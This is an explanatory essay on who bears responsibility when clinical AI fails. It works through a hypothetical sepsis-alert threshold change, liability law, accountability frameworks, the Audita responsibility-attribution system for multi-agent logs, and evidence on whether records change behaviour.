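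Evidence about treatment has to come from medical research. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of electronic sepsis alerts on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. With the alerts, the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower. The software used a simple rule based on vital signs, so the result may not carry over to a machine-learning model. In a 2022 study of an AI warning system at five American hospitals, Roy Adams and colleagues found that the relative risk of dying was about 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That study wasn't randomised, and patients whose staff respond quickly may differ in other ways.

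Suppose the sepsis patient died. If the 15% figure applies and the alerts themselves kill nobody, then of every 100 patients who died without alerts, 15 would have lived with them:

```
P(alert would have saved a patient who died) = 1 - 0.85 = 0.15
```

A court in England normally asks whether careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and a 15% chance that it would have is well short of enough. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, in the 1960s, a casualty doctor carelessly sent away a man who had swallowed arsenic. His widow lost because treatment would have come too late to save him. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages for a delayed diagnosis that cut a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Many American states do compensate patients for a lost chance, so whether the family receives any money could depend on where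 they sue, even if the records are the same.

The 15% is an average, and this patient's chance may have been much higher. Normal blood pressure at 02:14 and an infection that common antibiotics kill would both suggest that it was. The decision entry preserves the measurements, but a medical expert has to interpret them.

Courts also compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. A careful vendor might have chosen 0.35 rather than leaving the threshold alone. If the score first reached 0.35 at 03:59, that choice would have given staff two hours instead of almost four. If the vendor's only fault was sending the notice to the wrong department, the family has to show that a properly informed hospital would have refused the change. Medical Brief reports a similar warning from Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, that patients may struggle to propose a reasonable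 alternative design or to prove that an AI system caused a poor outcome.

### Facts, causes, duties and costs

The investigator's report should keep four questions apart, because the records go much further with some than with others:

| Question | What the records settle | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The score, both thresholds, the screen, the approval and the notice | What the doctor understood, and what staff told each other |
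| What caused the harm? | At 0.30 the software would have sent an alert at 02:14 | Whether staff would have acted, and whether treatment would have worked |
| Who had a duty? | Who approved the change and which system received the notice | Whether 71% was acceptable, and whether one message to IT was enough |
| Who should bear the cost? | What the contract and insurance policies say | How the law, or a settlement, divides the loss |

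Ryan, Porter and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and lawyers at York, make similar distinctions in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. They distinguish between the responsibilities that come with a role, causal responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. They treat people as morally responsible if it is fair to ask them to justify what they did. Such people may have a good justification, so they are not necessarily to blame. An AI system can be causally but not morally responsible.

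Their method starts with a chart of who was supposed to do what. After an accident, the analyst marks each task that went wrong with a word such as "late" or "insufficient" and changes the type of responsibility to match. They applied it to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software kept reclassifying her, lost track of her path each time, and warned the safety driver too late. The driver was distracted, and Uber had assessed the risks poorly and had not monitored the driver's attention. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

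The chart could not show who inside Uber was answerable, because the accident report named no individuals. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Personal signatures in the sepsis vendor's release log would partly solve it, but only for recorded decisions. Ryan and colleagues' second example is an AI tool that predicts complications of diabetes. They found that about 15% of the data were missing for patients from deprived areas, compared with about 5% for others. Many clinics had contributed to those gaps over many years, and nobody had been collecting the data to train AI, so no signature would identify one responsible person. Ryan and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real system's safety case.

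In their Delft proposal, *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), Bagave, Westberg and colleagues make each organisation accountable for its own products and processes. They argue that the clinician and the AI team should answer jointly for the clinical decision, because a doctor who relies on an opaque model neither fully controls nor fully understands that decision. Joint accountability should also encourage the two sides to share information rather than look for a scapegoat.

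That is a good basis for the hospital and vendor to work out how to prevent another case. It is less useful for dividing a bill between them, because the framework has no rule for deciding each party's share. Parties who share accountability can also each wait for the other to act, as the vendor and the hospital's IT department may have done here. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework empirically.

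In most US states, health-care providers are liable if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). The American Medical Association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also opposes vendors' indemnification clauses, which can pass a vendor's losses on to the hospital. By the association's principle, the sepsis vendor would be responsible for the patients it knew the 0.40 threshold would miss, and the hospital for a notice that never got past its IT department. The framework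 is a policy proposal, though, and a court would apply existing law.

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes two physicians who insist that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes. Clinicians can be accountable in this way without being liable for a vendor's choices. The sepsis doctor, for example, can owe the family an explanation of what happened at 02:20 without owing them compensation for harm caused by the threshold the vendor set.

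### Audita: calculating responsibility among AI agents

If several AI agents had passed instructions to one another before the collapse, the investigator would have many more possible causes to test. Du and Chen designed Audita to do this automatically for fleets of robots and the software that commands them. It works as follows:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends. The message cites the earlier messages that prompted it and states the effect its author intends.
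2. A recorder collects the messages in batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and chains the batches together.
3. After an accident, Audita follows the citations backwards. It separates messages that pass every check from suspect and missing ones, and uses only the first group as evidence.
4. It discards any command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the accident.
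5. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages, or required messages that nobody sent, that made the difference. It then reruns the events with those changed to confirm that the risk of the accident falls.
6. It compares each party's conduct with a list of duties registered in advance.

Each cause gets a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1:

```
degree = 1 / (|X| + |W|)
```

Here |X| is the number of things that have to change to prevent the outcome, and |W| is the number of other facts that have to stay fixed for the change to work. Suppose the outcome is that no alert reached the ward. If restoring the threshold of 0.30 would have been enough to get an alert through, the vendor's change has a degree of 1. Now suppose a hospital technician had also muted the ward's alerts that night. Undoing only one of the two actions would not have let an alert through, so X contains both,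 and each has a degree of 1/2.

These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the damages. Suppose the patient would have received treatment if either the vendor had kept the old threshold or the doctor had acted on the score without an alert. The vendor's change and the doctor's inaction then each have a degree of 1, for a total of 2.

Audita finds a party culpable only if that party breached a duty and the degree is above zero. Du and Chen's main theorem guarantees that a party whose own recorded conduct met its registered duties is never found culpable, even if others with valid keys conspire against it. Conspirators can still make an innocent party a real cause of harm. For example, an agent could behave well until it receives a message from the innocent party, then issue a harmful command and cite that message. Because the harm would not have happened without the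 message, Audita reports the innocent party as involved but not culpable, and it identifies the agents that set up the scheme.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions: the system can be rerun exactly, the parties influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a key. A hospital ward would not meet the first two, because a doctor's decisions can't be rerun exactly and staff talk to one another without recording it. Another theorem shows that when parties can make honest mistakes, no method that relies on the record alone can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

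Du and Chen tested Audita on language-model agents solving school maths problems and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident reports. The error in the first two rows below is the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility.

| Test | Audita | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Maths agents, error | 0.159 | 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for the best rival method |
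| Five types of simulated accident, average error | 0.000 | 0.303 to 0.343 for language-model judges |
| 300 accidents with no culprit | Blamed nobody | Language-model judges blamed somebody in every run |
| Forged log entries | Verdict unchanged | With an unsigned log, an innocent party took the blame in all 450 tests |
| 600 attacks by insiders with valid keys | Victim never found culpable | Victim became a full cause in all 600 |
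| 184 logs of events that nobody can rerun | Named the right agent 40.8% of the time | 41.3% to 51.1% for language-model judges |

The low error rates show only that Audita accurately calculates responsibility as it defines it, because the correct answers use the same definition. A judge may define responsibility differently. Audita had no advantage in the last row, which is closest to an ordinary hospital investigation. Computing time doubles with each additional possible cause, which limits an analysis to about eight causes if it has to finish within a second. When the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not wrongly assign any.

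Whoever writes the list of duties strongly influences the verdict. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causes of each incident the same, the finding on culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. If the sepsis vendor's registered duties didn't include telling clinicians about a new threshold, Audita would report the vendor as a cause of the missing alert but clear it of fault.

### False entries, chosen fields and good paperwork

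Cryptography can't expose an entry that was false when written, but the investigator can look for other records that a real event would have left. A test on past patients should have a list of those patients, a file of their scores and a record of the computer that ran it. The investigator can also rerun the test. If the vendor's report gives a sensitivity of 80% at the new threshold and a rerun on the same 200 septic patients gives 71%, somebody has to explain the difference. The rerun exposes the error but doesn't show whether the developer lied, because a developer who believed the wrong figure would have written the same entry.

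Bias in the choice of fields is harder to detect because every entry may be true. Suppose the vendor's form offers three reasons for changing a threshold: "fewer false alarms", "software fault" and "customer request". An engineer who raised the threshold because a sales manager feared losing a contract will probably choose "customer request". Leaving out patients the system missed, or logging the doctor's work in more detail than the vendor's, biases the record in the same way.

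Vendors, clinicians and patients' representatives should agree on the log's fields before anyone needs them, and the log should record any later change to those fields. The investigator should also list the relevant facts that no field could have captured, or readers will assume that the log covers everything that mattered.

A vendor can also document every step properly and still sell a poor model. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used, among the cases where responsibility for clinical AI was unclear or poorly exercised. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients. It missed 67% of those with sepsis, even though it generated alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital. A perfect release log would not have revealed this, because it would have contained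 only the developer's own test results.

*The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes alongside audits of how developers work, because of such gaps between test results and performance in use. For the sepsis model, the hospital would count each month how many patients with confirmed sepsis had received an alert. If the number fell, records of decisions would help the hospital find out why.

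### Accountability as part of daily work

*Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) raises a deeper objection to relying on logs. It argues that people at work hold one another to account mainly through what colleagues can see, ask and take for granted. A formal account, such as a log entry, is the same for every reader, whereas someone answering a colleague's "why did you do that?" fits the answer to the person and the situation, and can try again if it isn't understood. Most of the time nobody needs to ask, because competent colleagues can already see why an action makes sense.

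The sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner studied a psychiatric clinic in California in the 1950s. Most of its files lacked information that seemed important, which made them poor statistical records. Yet staff could use them well, because they knew the patients, the colleagues who had written the notes and how the clinic worked. Similarly, an investigator who sees that a doctor viewed a screen for four seconds and wrote no note may suspect neglect, while another night doctor would recognise a routine glance between two examinations.

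Procter and colleagues observed that at team meetings in British breast cancer care, radiologists, pathologists, nurses and surgeons presented their findings and questioned one another's before agreeing on treatment. A log could record the decision but omit the questioning that made it trustworthy.

This is a strong argument against relying on a log alone, but a weaker one against keeping it. The sepsis patient's family don't belong to the team and can't rely on its shared understanding. Colleagues may also share bad habits, and they have reasons to protect each other. The Horizon defendants needed records because they were not part of the conversations at Fujitsu. Procter and colleagues acknowledge that breast-screening reports have to satisfy later reviewers as well as the next radiologist. Their fieldwork predates current AI and involved film mammograms, though they argue that the need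 to account for one's work has not changed.

One proposal is a "system biography", a growing record of an AI system's past cases that includes the system's output, the clinicians' response and the eventual diagnosis for each. Clinicians could search it for similar patients when they doubted a result. The doctor might have learned from a biography of the sepsis model that one in five patients with a score of 0.31 turned out to have sepsis. The investigator can also go through the timeline with staff who work nights on that ward before drawing conclusions from it.

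### Whether records change what people do

Bryson argues for records on the assumption that people take more care if they may have to answer for their actions. The closest hospital evidence is about staff who look at patients' files without a good reason. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large American teaching hospital whose monitoring system had caught them doing this. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say that it had identified the access and that this was a privacy violation, and sent nothing to the other 225.

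Over the seven months of the trial, four of the warned employees (2%) accessed patient records without authorisation again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The title calls the trial nonrandomised, but the researchers report choosing the recipients of the emails at random. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records.

The difference is large, but it shows the effect of the warnings rather than of logging, since the system recorded everyone in both groups. Two in five of those who got no email snooped again, so a log that nobody appears to read may deter very little. Nearly all the repeat violations involved the same patient as the first, so the emails mostly stopped people from returning to one file. Staff also know that snooping is wrong and can easily stop. A tired doctor who misreads a score isn't choosing to break a rule,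 and an email the next day would come too late to help the patient.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 employees of a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment for violations was more certain or more severe were more likely to say they intended to follow the privacy policy. Computer monitoring affected the link between certainty of punishment and intention to comply. The survey measured stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than the trial's count of actual behaviour.

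Evidence from transport is also mixed. Airliners have carried flight recorders for decades, and investigators have used them to find faults that led to safer designs. Because nearly every airliner carries one, there is no good comparison group to show whether recorders make crews more careful. Under international rules, accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so the benefits may come more from learning than from fear. Data recorders in road vehicles allow a better comparison. In a study published in 2000, Peter Wouters and John Bos compared Dutch and Belgian vehicle fleets with and without recorders and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders. The researchers matched the fleets but didn't assign the recorders at random.

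In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box" that records its sensor data and internal decisions. They argued that without this record, investigators could not find out why a robot had caused an accident. This is a good reason to install the recorders, but it isn't evidence that robot makers would then design more carefully.

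No published trial appears to have tested whether tamper-evident records change the behaviour of clinicians who use AI or of the companies that supply it. A health service could run such a trial by requiring a randomly chosen half of its vendors to publish every threshold and prompt change in a witnessed log, while the others kept their usual private records. After a year, it could compare how many changes each group tested before release, how many notices reached the wards, and how many septic patients went without an alert.
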